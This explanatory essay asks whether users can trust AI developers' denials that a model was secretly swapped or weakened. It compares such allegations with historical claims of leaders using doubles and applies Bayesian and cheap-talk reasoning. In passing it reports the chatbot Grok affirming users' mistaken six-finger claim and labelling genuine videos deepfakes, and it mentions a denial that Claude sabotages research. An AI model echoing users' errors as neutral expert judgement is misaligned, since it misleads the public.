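# Unverifiable claims that an AI model has been secretly replaced, and trust in what developers say

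## What does it mean to say that an AI model has been replaced by a double?

A double, or decoy, is a person or thing that someone presents as another to deceive observers. Rulers and generals have used doubles to draw danger away from themselves or to mislead an enemy about where they are. Doubles work only if they are kept secret, so good records are rare and many alleged cases remain uncertain decades later. Announcing that an enemy leader uses a double, even without proof, makes that leader look like a coward who dares not appear in person. Such an announcement can serve as a psychological operation, meaning the planned use of information to change what an opponent's soldiers or public feel, believe and do. A false allegation of a double is such a claim made by someone who knows it is false or does not care whether it is true.

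Some leaders have used doubles, so accusing a leader of using one is never obviously absurd. But the accusation alone is poor evidence, because some leaders' enemies have made it falsely.

Users of AI services sometimes say they suspect something similar, that the company has secretly put a cheaper or weaker model behind the name they chose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial motive for this. Large models cost a lot to run, so a provider that bills for a large one and serves a small one keeps the difference. A provider may also have a more innocent reason, such as sending requests to a less busy model when the requested version is overloaded. Either way, the user has little besides the returned text to go on. The idea of a double needs more explanation for an AI model than for a general, who has only one body.

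### Behind the name

Users of ChatGPT (made by OpenAI) or Claude (made by Anthropic) see a model name in a menu, a text box and the answers. Programmers who use the same models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, see somewhat more.

A model's name covers several layers. The most basic is the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model computes its answers. Developers freeze them in versions called snapshots, often with a date in the name. The other layers apply at serving time, when the finished model answers users. They include the system prompt (standing instructions that the company puts in front of the user's words), the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering), the numerical precision of the arithmetic, a router (software that decides which model answers a request) and safeguards. Many safeguards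 are classifiers, which Anthropic describes as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for something in a restricted area or when the model produces it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about their services to follow one request through in outline.

1. The service turns the name into a snapshot. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a reference page for programmers, the company guarantees that a name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 always leads to the same fixed snapshot. The short name claude-sonnet-4-5, for an older model, leads to whichever dated snapshot of that version is newest. OpenAI also offers a name that moves by design: OpenAI's *Changelog* records new snapshots behind "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Menus can be just as loose. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the entry "Latest" can stand for GPT-6.2 at the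 ordinary thinking levels and for the older GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level.

2. The product wraps the question in a system prompt, sets the effort and attaches the earlier conversation. Small edits matter here. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, asking the model to keep its remarks between steps to 25 words. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the result: weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests then turned up a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company took the line out after four days.

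3. A classifier reads the question. If it fires, the service may refuse, or it may use a fallback, which means handing the request to another, usually weaker, model when a safeguard or a shortage of capacity requires it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the procedure for Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026. By default a programmer gets a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber". A programmer who has switched fallback on gets an answer from another model, and the response names that model. For about an hour afterwards, follow-up questions in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model without Fable 5 seeing them.

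4. A router picks the model or the machine. In mid-2026 ChatGPT could move a question from its fast Instant model to its slower Thinking model, and OpenAI noted that the user might see no trace of this when the reasoning was brief. An employer can have a hand in it too: OpenAI lets the administrator of a company account redirect the automatic router to a smaller model. Usage limits have a similar effect. On the $200 plan, ChatGPT switches from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking once the weekly allowance runs out.

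5. The weights produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and sampling software draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers from a service in perfect order. Precision enters here. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in which parts of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and parts at 32-bit. The parts disagreed about which token was most probable, and the best candidate sometimes vanished from the draw. Nobody had touched the weights.

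6. A classifier can also interrupt an answer halfway. With fallback on, a second model may then carry on from the partial text. If the answer is streaming to the screen, its opening data have already named the first model, and only a marker further down shows that another one finished the job.

### Five kinds of change

A user who notices worse answers could be looking at any of the following.

- A substitution: different weights answer under the name of the model the user chose. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, its classifiers sent traffic that looked like risky hacking work to the less capable GPT-5.2, as OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains, at a time when notices telling users of the switch were still only planned.
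- A hidden limitation: the named model answers, but the developer has deliberately weakened it for some requests without telling the user. Fable 5 came out with a safeguard of this kind for requests about building frontier AI models.
- Changed settings: the weights stay and something around them moves. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026 because users seemed to prefer faster responses.
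- An accidental fault: a bug in image encoding made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding pictures until OpenAI fixed it on 25 September 2026.
- An announced replacement: OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 and continued existing conversations on their successors.

A silent change is any change to the system that answers under a model's name that the company does not tell users about. It can be a substitution, a hidden limitation, a changed setting or an unreported fault. Only a substitution closely resembles a double, and the resemblance is complete only if the company means to deceive.

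An open fallback differs from a substitution in that users are told about it. Under Anthropic's arrangement for Fable 5, the second model answers under its own name. The Codex case was less clear. OpenAI had published the rule for rerouting, but according to the notice quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum, it was still planning to add in-product messages. A user who had read the documentation knew that rerouting existed, but could not tell whether it had just happened when an answer was disappointing.

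The Fable 5 safeguard also shows that a developer can disclose a limitation as a general policy without telling users when it is applied. Anthropic described the safeguard in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. It wrote that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user", in a passage quoted at length by the programmer Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The safeguard would work by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal computation or lightly retraining the model, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Light retraining is harder to distinguish from substitution, because it adjusts or adds weights. Anthropic soon changed the policy after protests, and Willison reported that flagged requests would now fall back openly to another model.

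Quantization is another awkward case. Providers use it to save memory by storing each weight with fewer digits. Cai and colleagues count a quantized copy as an alternative model, though a provider might call it the same model, served more cheaply. The stricter usage seems better, because the weights producing the answers are no longer the ones that produced the advertised results.

Nor does a substitution have to be total. In one of the schemes that Cai and colleagues analyse, the provider serves the genuine model with probability p and a cheaper one the rest of the time, so that the user's answers come from a mixture:

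P_mixed(y | x) = p · P_spec(y | x) + (1 − p) · P_alt(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, P_spec the behaviour of the advertised model and P_alt that of the substitute. As p approaches 1, the mixture becomes harder to tell from the advertised model. A model can therefore be partly replaced, unlike a ruler whose double appears at a parade.

### What "we have not changed the model" leaves open

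If "the model" means the weights, that sentence can be true while the service gets worse. Anthropic tells programmers on its versioning page that the weights behind a given name stay fixed, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. It says an update to these components is the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts behaving differently.

In the spring of 2026, Claude got worse in Claude Code even though its weights stayed the same. When users complained, Anthropic confirmed that its API and the systems that run the model were unaffected, and added that it never intentionally degrades its models. But changes to Claude Code had made its requests to the model worse. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the tool's default effort from high to medium, with an explanation in a dialog box. From 26 March, a bug threw away the model's earlier reasoning on every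 turn in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is true only on a narrow reading, because its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and it chose medium anyway to cut delays. It later called this the wrong tradeoff.

Models with different names can also have the same weights. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that the two have the same underlying weights. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacks them and is available only to a small group of vetted partners. On cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5 scores about as well as the older Opus 4.8 because its classifiers route those tasks to Opus 4.8. Two products with identical weights can therefore differ a good deal,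 and "chat-latest" can keep its name through any number of new snapshots.

Someone who alleges or denies a swap could be talking about the weights, the weights together with their settings, or the whole service. Users interact only with the service, so accusations nearly always start there, and a denial about the weights alone does not contradict them.

### Who can see what

The developer holds the weights, the settings and the records of which machine answered each request, but it can still be wrong about its own service, so an early denial can be sincere but mistaken. When three faults degraded Claude in August and September 2025, Anthropic found that its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems appeared. In the Claude Code case, the company took more than a week to find and confirm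 the cause of the lost reasoning.

Companies that resell access to models can also reroute requests. GitHub offers programmers models from other companies, and when its supplier returned errors for GPT-5.3-Codex in July 2026, GitHub (2026) automatically rerouted the traffic. Service under the same model name can also differ between platforms. One of the 2025 faults sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. In the worst hour it affected 16% of them, but the peak was 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock platform, and the figure stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A Google customer who said nothing had changed and a subscriber who complained of a change would both have been right.

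A paying user of an app sees the model's name and any notices the developer chooses to show. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* is a help page for people who have just seen such a notice. A programmer gets more detail, including a field in every response that names the model and, where fallback is on, a record of each attempt. All this information comes from the developer's own software, so anyone who doubts the developer has the same reason to doubt it.

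Outside testers work from a model's answers to prompts. Cai and colleagues define the task as deciding whether P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for the prompts that matter, where P_actual is the behaviour of the system that is answering and P_spec is that of the advertised model. This requires a trusted sample of the advertised model's answers. If a model's weights are public, testers can run a copy themselves. For Claude or GPT-6 they cannot, so they have to use answers collected earlier from the same company. Any other change in behaviour, such as one caused by a new system prompt or a bug, would also break the equality, so a positive result shows that the service differs but not why.

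Testers have also lost some of their tools. In March 2025, OpenAI's API still returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic's returned none. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without these probabilities and without a way to control how randomly the model picks tokens. Anthropic rejects custom sampling settings on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Users lack a checkable statement, meaning one that someone other than the speaker can test, with a real chance of exposing it if it is false. The model's name in a response is not checkable by itself, but it could become so through attestation, which is signed evidence, produced by hardware, of which software and weights a computer is running. Cai and colleagues regard this kind of secure hardware as a path to provable answers, though providers would have to install it.

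## What happens when a leader uses a double, or is falsely said to?

In May 1944, M. E. Clifton James, an actor who had joined the British army's pay corps, impersonated General Bernard Montgomery. The British had announced that Montgomery would command the land forces in the invasion of France. Their planners reasoned that if a spy saw him in the Mediterranean a day or two before the landings, the Germans would assume they had at least another week. Historians can compare what the British intended with what the Germans did, which is rare in cases involving a double. Oneindia's *Nazi spy duped by failed Oz actor in 'Monty's Double' hoax* (2010) recounts the story from files that MI5, the British security service, had recently released.

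James had the right face and little else. Montgomery neither drank nor smoked, and James did both heavily. He had also lost a finger in the First World War, so he wore a plastic one. Two earlier candidates had dropped out, one because he was several inches too tall and the other because he broke his leg. (Keith Banwell, a soldier who toured the Middle East as a second false Montgomery, was too tall as well. He had orders never to get out of the car.)

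On 26 May James landed at Gibraltar, where the governor greeted him as an old friend. The British staged this for Ignacio Molina, a Spanish liaison officer whom MI5 knew to be a German agent. They had invited Molina to a meeting at Government House and left him in a room where he was almost certain to see James arrive. When Molina asked questions, an official pretended to be embarrassed and told him that Montgomery was on his way to Algiers. Molina drove across the border and made an urgent telephone call. British codebreakers then intercepted a message from Madrid telling Berlin that Montgomery had arrived.

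The performance convinced the spy, and the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, sent urgent questions about Montgomery's whereabouts to agents who were secretly working for the British. But there is no sign that the news reached the German command in France or changed anyone's view of the threat. According to captured German generals, intelligence officers believed that Montgomery had really been there but that his trip was a feint. They may already have been suspicious. Earlier that month, a man in Spain who sold invented intelligence had reported a meeting of senior Allied officers in Gibraltar, and German documents indicate that his customers doubted it.

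The historian Joshua Levine attributes the failure to timing. The plan depended on a sighting a day or two before the invasion, but James appeared eleven days before it. A general could easily fly to North Africa and back in that time.

The British public heard a more flattering version. In November 1945, The War Illustrated's *Now It Can Be Told!* credited the double with deceiving Hitler's High Command about the date of D-Day. When James died in 1963, Montgomery said that James had fooled the Germans at a critical time. Both claims go well beyond the German evidence. Even a real double who is seen by a real spy may achieve much less than people later believe.

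### Two kinds of deception

In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a collection of studies prepared for the CIA, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) write that a deceiver has three goals: to shape what the target believes, to influence what the target then does, and to benefit from that action. They note that people often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first. James's trip seems to be an example, since the Germans apparently believed that Montgomery was in Gibraltar but did nothing useful to the Allies as a result.

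Daniel and Herbig also distinguish two kinds of deception by their effect on the target. A misleading deception builds up one false possibility until the target relies on it entirely. Before attacking the Soviet Union in June 1941, Germany made its build-up on the border look like an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain. The deception also exploited Stalin's expectation that Germany would send an ultimatum first, and it left him certain of something false.

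An ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unsure what to believe. Bodyguard, the Allied deception plan for the Normandy landings, which included James's trip, used a good deal of this. The Allies pretended to threaten Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans didn't find every threat convincing, but they had to consider all of them, and they kept troops in Norway and the Balkans that they needed in France. A target facing several possibilities may also wait for better information before deciding, which gives the deceiver time.

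US Army doctrine still uses the distinction. As the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported, the doctrine describes deceptions that reduce ambiguity as making an enemy commander "especially certain and very wrong". They work by confirming what the commander already believes, and often succeed against strong-minded commanders who accept a higher level of risk.

Daniel and colleagues observe that a misleading deception tends to turn into an ambiguity-increasing one, because a prudent commander keeps something in reserve for the other possibilities. Even the pretence that the main invasion would come at Calais did not fully convince the Germans. Daniel and colleagues estimate that, just before D-Day, it had moved them about three quarters of the way from utter confusion to certainty about the wrong thing.

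A ruler who sends a double to a parade wants the crowd to believe that the double is the ruler. If people learn that the ruler has doubles, anyone they later see appearing as the ruler could be the ruler or a double. That may suit the ruler, since an assassin can no longer be sure of the target, but it also makes real appearances less convincing.

A false allegation that a leader uses a double creates this second situation without a real double. The accuser only has to make people wonder whether the leader is ill, in hiding or dead, without convincing them of any particular story. After 2001, for instance, people who suspected that a double was playing Osama bin Laden in his video messages disagreed about whether the double had been hired by bin Laden himself or by enemies trying to frame him. Daniel and Herbig say that the lie in an ambiguity-increasing deception must be plausible and must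 matter enough that the target cannot ignore it. Real doubles such as James have made the allegation plausible, and it nearly always matters whether a country's leader is alive.

### Stalin and Saddam Hussein

Most alleged doubles left no records like the MI5 files. The main evidence that Joseph Stalin used doubles comes from men who said they had been one. One of them, known only as Rashid, claimed that the KGB used him at public functions after the Second World War. He said he had trained for two years with Aleksei Dikiy, an actor who played Stalin in propaganda films. Rashid also said there were other doubles, though he had never met one. He said he had heard of a man who lived in Stalin's country house and stood in for him during Stalin's last years.

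Felix Dadaev came forward in 2008, aged 88, with a book about his work as Stalin's double. The Russian government had given him permission to tell the story, which is mild support for it, since officials might have objected if they thought he was a fraud. But permission to publish is much weaker evidence than archival records would be. James also had a book to sell, but his account is believable because the spy's reports and the intercepted message agree with it. Rashid's story about the man in the country house is hearsay, and if he was telling the truth about himself, his job had been to deceive people.

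In 2003 the German television network ZDF broadcast an analysis of Saddam Hussein's television appearances and concluded that doubles frequently replaced him. The positions of his facial features and blemishes seemed to differ from one appearance to the next. Jerrold Post, who had founded the CIA's unit for psychological profiles, supported the conclusion. There was also a claim that the Austrian politician Jörg Haider had met a double when he thought he was meeting Saddam.

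Ala Bashir, Saddam's personal physician, later dismissed the stories about doubles as nonsense. He knew Saddam's face and body at first hand, and when an Indian newspaper printed his denial in 2010, Saddam was dead and no longer needed protection. But Bashir could have treated the real Saddam for years without knowing who stood on a balcony on a given day. The measurements were more direct, since they were of the broadcasts themselves. However, the apparent distance between two points on a face changes with the angle of the head, the lens and the expression, so a discrepancy suggests a double only if it is larger than the differences between two films of the same man. Without such a comparison, the physician's word seems to me slightly better evidence than the measurements would be.

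### Allegations about Putin

Rumours that Vladimir Putin uses doubles are much older than his full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A Russian security chief denied them as early as August 2000, and in the 2010s a joke table of Putin's supposed doubles, with nicknames such as "Banquet" and "Diplomat", circulated online. During the war, Ukrainian officials also began discussing the rumours.

Kyrylo Budanov, who headed Ukraine's military intelligence, said on television in August 2022 that Putin's ears looked different in different appearances. That October, in an interview for The Mail on Sunday's *Putin using three body doubles who've had surgery to look like him* (2022), he said Ukraine knew of three doubles and there could be more. He said all of them had had plastic surgery but could be identified by their height, gestures and earlobes, and that the Kremlin had once used them only on special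 occasions but now did so routinely. He also asked whether the real Putin still existed. In the same interview, he called for a new political order in Moscow and asked Britain for air defence systems.

The next day, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the claim nonsense, which he would presumably have done whether or not it was true. TASS's *Kremlin dismisses Ukrainian intelligence's claims on 'Putin's doubles' as nonsense* also cites a 2020 interview in which Putin said that the idea of using doubles for his safety had come up in the early 2000s and that he had rejected it. This answer is more informative than Peskov's, but it also confirms that people around Putin had considered the idea.

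In May 2023 Budanov again spoke of at least three doubles who appeared from time to time. Espreso's *Russia has "collective Putin"* reports a television interview in which he said that doubles had attended all the serious official events of the previous six months. He said that Putin had "definitely existed" and that he was sure the real Putin had started the war. But he thought it made no difference whether Putin was still alive, because a "collective Putin" was now keeping the balance between two rival camps in the Kremlin.

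Some of the supporting evidence was poor. After Putin visited the occupied city of Mariupol in March 2023, the intelligence service's spokesman, Andrii Yusov, said that a double had gone instead. An adviser to Ukraine's interior minister posted three photographs of Putin's chin and asked whether they showed the same person. Fact-checkers found that one of the photographs was taken in 2020, not 2023, and that another was captioned with the wrong place.

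Facial measurement worked no better on Putin than it had on Saddam. Researchers in Japan compared Putin at the 2023 Moscow victory parade with the man who had driven across the Crimean Bridge and the man who had visited Mariupol. They got matches of only 53% and 40%, and concluded that he probably had at least one double. The news outlet Meduza ran pictures of the supposed doubles through Amazon's face-recognition software and got similarities of 99.6% to 99.9%. Percentages from different systems aren't directly comparable, but the conclusions contradict each other, so readers could choose the one they preferred.

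Whether Budanov's claims were a false allegation of a double depends on whether he believed them. No credible evidence for the doubles has emerged, he had obvious reasons to make Putin look sick, frightened or absent, and he told the Mail on Sunday that Ukraine was using all means to defeat Russia, but none of this shows what he thought. Intelligence officers can misread photographs, and some journalists who cover Putin also privately suspected a double after noticing that he broke his own strict quarantine rules to mingle with crowds. The Russian outlet Proekt reviewed a year of Putin's public events and attributed this behavior to an upcoming election. Budanov's remark that it did not matter whether Putin was alive was about who was running Russia, so it is not an admission that he was careless with the truth.

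A rumour in October 2023 made intent even harder to establish. General SVR, a Telegram channel with about half a million subscribers, claimed that Putin had gone into cardiac arrest, and people were soon posting that he had died on 26 October and that a double had taken over. The political analyst Valery Solovey added that the body was in a refrigerator at one of Putin's residences. Peskov called the story an absurd hoax. Snopes found no evidence for it and reported that Ukrainian intelligence blamed the Kremlin. Yusov said the Russian authorities spread the rumours to see how the public, the elite and the media would react.

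The same spokesman had said in March that a double went to Mariupol. Both of his claims could be true, since a government might use doubles and also spread false stories about them. But in his published remarks, Yusov described a motive for the Kremlin and gave no proof that it had acted on it. It is still unknown who started the rumour, or why. A Russian trying to work out what was going on now had at least four possibilities to consider: a dead president, a living one who used doubles, a Kremlin experiment on public opinion, and a Ukrainian operation. This uncertainty had the effect of ambiguity-increasing deception, whether or not anyone planned it.

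### When proof of life backfires

Answering such a rumour by showing the leader can make it worse if the evidence looks faked. In July 1995, when heart trouble had kept the Russian president Boris Yeltsin out of sight for weeks, his staff released a photograph to quiet the talk about his health. The picture later appeared to be a manipulated version of one taken months before, and the talk got worse. People who might have put up with silence now had a reason to think that the Kremlin was hiding something.

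Three years later a member of the Russian parliament, Aleksandr Salii, asked prosecutors to investigate whether a double had replaced Yeltsin after his heart surgery in November 1996. Salii said that he and his colleagues had studied about 1,500 photographs. They argued that the real Yeltsin had always hidden his injured hand while the new one often showed it, but the photographs would look the same if Yeltsin had simply changed his habit.

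Yeltsin's photograph backfired because something seemed wrong with it. Benjamin Netanyahu's experience in March 2026, when Israel and the United States were at war with Iran, suggests that real footage can backfire too. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces how a rumour of the Israeli prime minister's death grew.

The rumour that Netanyahu was dead began on 9 March with a claim that Iranian missiles had killed his brother. A related story about an attack on Netanyahu's home seems to have come from Tasnim, a news agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which was quoting a guest on a programme of the Russian-backed channel RT. People then began to treat ordinary events as evidence. Two American envoys cancelled a visit, Netanyahu missed a meeting on 11 March, and the US treasury secretary broke off a television interview because the president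 wanted him. A post that presented the interrupted interview as proof of Netanyahu's death drew 8.3 million views. Forgeries also circulated, including a video of a man who looked like Netanyahu lying on rubble and a screenshot in which his office seemed to say it was trying to contact him. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six social networks between 9 and 17 March.

After Netanyahu gave a press briefing by video on 12 March, users shared a blurred still in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers. Image generators were notorious for getting hands wrong, so the users concluded that the briefing was AI-generated and that he must be dead. Fact-checkers checked the footage and found five fingers on each hand throughout. Chowdhury (2026) explains in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* that the apparent sixth finger was the bulge of the palm below the little finger.

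By then many people had asked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Grok answered that the hand clearly had six fingers and called this a classic sign of AI. Users who distrusted both the government and the press now had what looked like a neutral technical opinion, although the chatbot had only repeated their mistake.

On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café near Jerusalem, in which he joked about his death and held up both hands. Viewers then pointed to the coffee, which they thought should have spilled, and to a till screen that they said showed the year 2024. Grok also labelled this video a deepfake. The next day he posted another, of himself chatting with people outdoors. A ring on his finger seemed to vanish in some frames, probably because of video compression. X's users used Community Notes, the platform's system for adding corrections to posts, to attach a warning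 that the video was fake. On 17 March he appeared with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, and again pointed out that he had five fingers on each hand.

Chowdhury sent the café video to WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, and three separate teams of experts found no significant evidence of AI manipulation. Some of their tools had flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. Tuquero consulted GetReal Security, a detection company, which also found no signs of AI. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results, but they established that the date on the till was in 2026. The café also published its own pictures of the visit, and the beams and shelves in the video matched those in a clip that the café's designers had posted the previous September.

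All this footage helped the rumour partly because it gave viewers more to search. Suppose, as an invented example, that each second of compressed video has a 1% chance of containing something that looks wrong. A one-minute clip then has a 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%, chance of containing at least one oddity. For three such clips, the chance is 1 − 0.99^180, or about 84%. If viewers count every oddity as evidence of forgery and never count the normal seconds as evidence against it, each new video makes them more confident, even when all the videos are real.

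Viewers behaved somewhat like this. Tal Hagin, an analyst who teaches the verification of AI-generated media, told Chowdhury that people started from the conclusion and looked for evidence to fit it. When someone showed them that the six fingers were an illusion, they moved on to the next supposed flaw without questioning the method that had produced the first mistake.

Each video also came from the office that the doubters suspected of faking videos. Netanyahu answered the claim about his fingers by holding up his hands to the camera, but anyone who thought they were watching a simulation would expect its makers to have corrected the fingers. His reply also made the next claim about a detail in a video look worth raising.

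Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, called the users' approach "poorly grounded forensic scepticism", meaning that they examined images closely without knowing how cameras, compression or AI tools produce them. Some scepticism was reasonable. One of the videos in circulation that week did show signs of AI generation, and Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026) reports that its researchers had earlier found an Israeli-backed campaign using AI-made videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. But people had no good grounds for thinking that this briefing was fake.

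### What the accuser gains, and how doubt ends

An allegation can help the accuser even if hardly anyone believes it, because the accused has to respond. Netanyahu took time during a war to prove that he had ten fingers. Peskov answered questions about doubles in October 2022 and four times in 2023, twice in April and again in October and November. That December, Putin answered one himself on his annual phone-in programme. Each reply gave newspapers another reason to print the accusation.

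The story can also do harm if people only wonder whether it is true. When Budanov spoke of a "collective Putin" and rival camps, he invited Russians to wonder who was giving the orders, and an official who wonders about that may be slower to obey. There is no public evidence that any Russian official reacted this way. By Daniel and Herbig's standard, the Ukrainian claims drew attention, but nobody has shown that they changed what Russia did or gave Ukraine an advantage.

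Such an allegation is also hard to direct only at an enemy. The US Army forbids its deception planners to target the American public, Congress or government, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but an intelligence chief who talks to a newspaper cannot choose who reads his claims. Budanov's claims reached British readers while he was asking their government for weapons, and if the claims were false, he was misleading an ally. The claims could even comfort some of Putin's supporters. The Russian psychologist Matvey Sokolovskiy has suggested that people who believe in the doubles may picture the real president as a kindly old man who would never have ordered repression or war.

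Claiming that a leader has been replaced is easy by comparison. The accuser seldom has to produce the double, and can explain away each appearance as the double's work. Verifying footage takes much longer than doubting it. Alberto Fittarelli of Citizen Lab called verification exhausting and said that not everyone has the resources to do it. He also warned that anyone who knows how manipulation works can exploit the general suspicion.

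Doubt has ended most clearly when the people responsible for a deception admitted it and others could check their account. Montgomery appeared in public in Normandy after the landings. The British press told the story of his double the following year and the details later came from MI5 files, both after the secret had lost its military value.

In Netanyahu's case, evidence from outside his office settled several smaller questions. The designers had filmed the café six months before anyone had a reason to fake it, and the till showed the right year. Huckabee's visit added a witness who did not work for Israel, but he represented its ally in the war, so a determined doubter could dismiss him too. On 20 March, Chowdhury judged that none of the first three videos was enough.

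A leader's death does not necessarily settle whether he used a double. Stalin died in 1953 and Saddam in 2006, and it is still uncertain how often, if ever, other men appeared in their place.

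## Why does a denial settle so little when nobody can check it?

People would expect an AI developer to deny a secret model swap whether or not one had happened, and the same is true of the Kremlin's denials that Putin uses doubles. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to work out how much such a denial should change anyone's mind.

### The arithmetic of a denial

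The rule is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance of a swap is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. After a denial:

odds of a swap after the denial = odds before × P(denial if swapped) / P(denial if not swapped)

How much a denial counts as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a developer that had swapped the model would deny it with how often an innocent developer would. A denial may be prompt, firm and well written, but if guilty developers issue equally good ones just as often, the ratio is 1 and the denial isn't evidence either way.

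All the numbers in this table, and in the worked examples after it, are illustrative.

| Evidence | Belief in a swap before | Chance of this evidence if swapped | Chance if not swapped | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial that costs a liar nothing | 20% | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| Denial when exposure is likely and costly | 20% | 30% | 95% | about 7% |
| Denial after an earlier concealment | 40% | 90% | 95% | about 39% |
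| Passing a test | 20% | 5% | 95% | about 1% |

If a lie costs nothing, the sum is 0.25 × 0.95/0.95 = 0.25, which is 20% again. The user has learned nothing. (The missing 5% allows for companies that say nothing while they investigate.)

If a guilty developer expects exposure and fears it, the odds of guilt after a denial become 0.25 × 0.30/0.95, or about 0.079, which is a probability of about 7%. A denial with the same wording is stronger evidence in this case because most guilty developers would have stayed silent. Guilty developers stay silent 70% of the time and innocent ones 5%, so silence raises the user's belief that the model was replaced from 20% to about 78%.

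When a developer has concealed something before, its denial is less convincing because users start out more suspicious and also conclude that the company would deny a swap if it had made one. Starting from the 7% case, the higher prior alone would leave belief in a swap at about 17%, and the higher chance of a denial after a real swap would alone leave it at about 19%. Both together leave it at 39%, hardly lower than before the denial. For example, a reader weighing Anthropic's denial that Claude sabotages research work has to decide how much the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 should count.

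The test changes the user's belief far more than any of the denials because a dishonest developer usually fails it. A failure would have raised that belief from 20% to about 83%.

Accusations follow the same rule. Suppose that in nine months out of ten somebody posts that a popular model has secretly got worse, whether or not the company has changed anything. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the post is no evidence either way. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls such a signal neutral. It is equally likely whatever the truth is, so it leaves every starting belief unchanged. A neutral accusation may still be true, but a week of neutral accusations and denials should not change a careful reader's mind. If users are somewhat quicker to complain about real changes, so that complaints appear in 90% of months with a swap and 60% of months without one, a complaint raises the probability of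 a swap from 20% to about 27%.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. In the model, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

In a simple version of the problem, the quality of a service can be anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer wants users to think it is 0.1 better than it is. The developer can then credibly send only two messages, "poor" for anything below 0.3 and "good" for anything above. At exactly 0.3, it wants users to believe 0.4. Users who hear "poor" expect 0.15, and users who hear "good" expect 0.65. Both are 0.25 away from 0.4, so the developer has no reason to prefer either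 message. With a finer scale, it would be tempted to exaggerate, and users would stop believing it. In general, the boundary is at 1/2 − 2b, where b is how much the developer wants users to overestimate the quality. Once b reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to zero and users can learn nothing from any message.

Denying a swap convincingly is harder still, because guilty and innocent developers both want users to believe the denial. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, notes that no message can carry information when the sender always wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions, whatever the truth. If some wording made users more trusting, guilty developers would use it too, and it would stop working.

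Wolitzky also points out that every game of cheap talk has a "babbling equilibrium", in which listeners ignore all messages. Speakers then have no reason to choose their words with care, so listeners are right to ignore them. Users and a developer can therefore be stuck in mutual distrust even on matters where their interests overlap enough for honest talk, such as how soon a fault will be fixed.

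In practice, a false denial usually has some consequences for the developer. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such cases between cheap talk, where lying has no consequences for the speaker, and statements that can be proved. The 7% case in the table falls in this middle range.

### When silence looks guilty

When claims can be proven, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this case with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, and the buyer can count them afterwards and hold the seller to the label. If the seller promises at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the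 box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even when it is low.

Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who may hide facts but not misstate them. In equilibrium the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is bad. If the buyer has time for only a few facts, the salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that every fact left out is no better than the worst one shown. A user could read a developer's chosen benchmark scores the same way.

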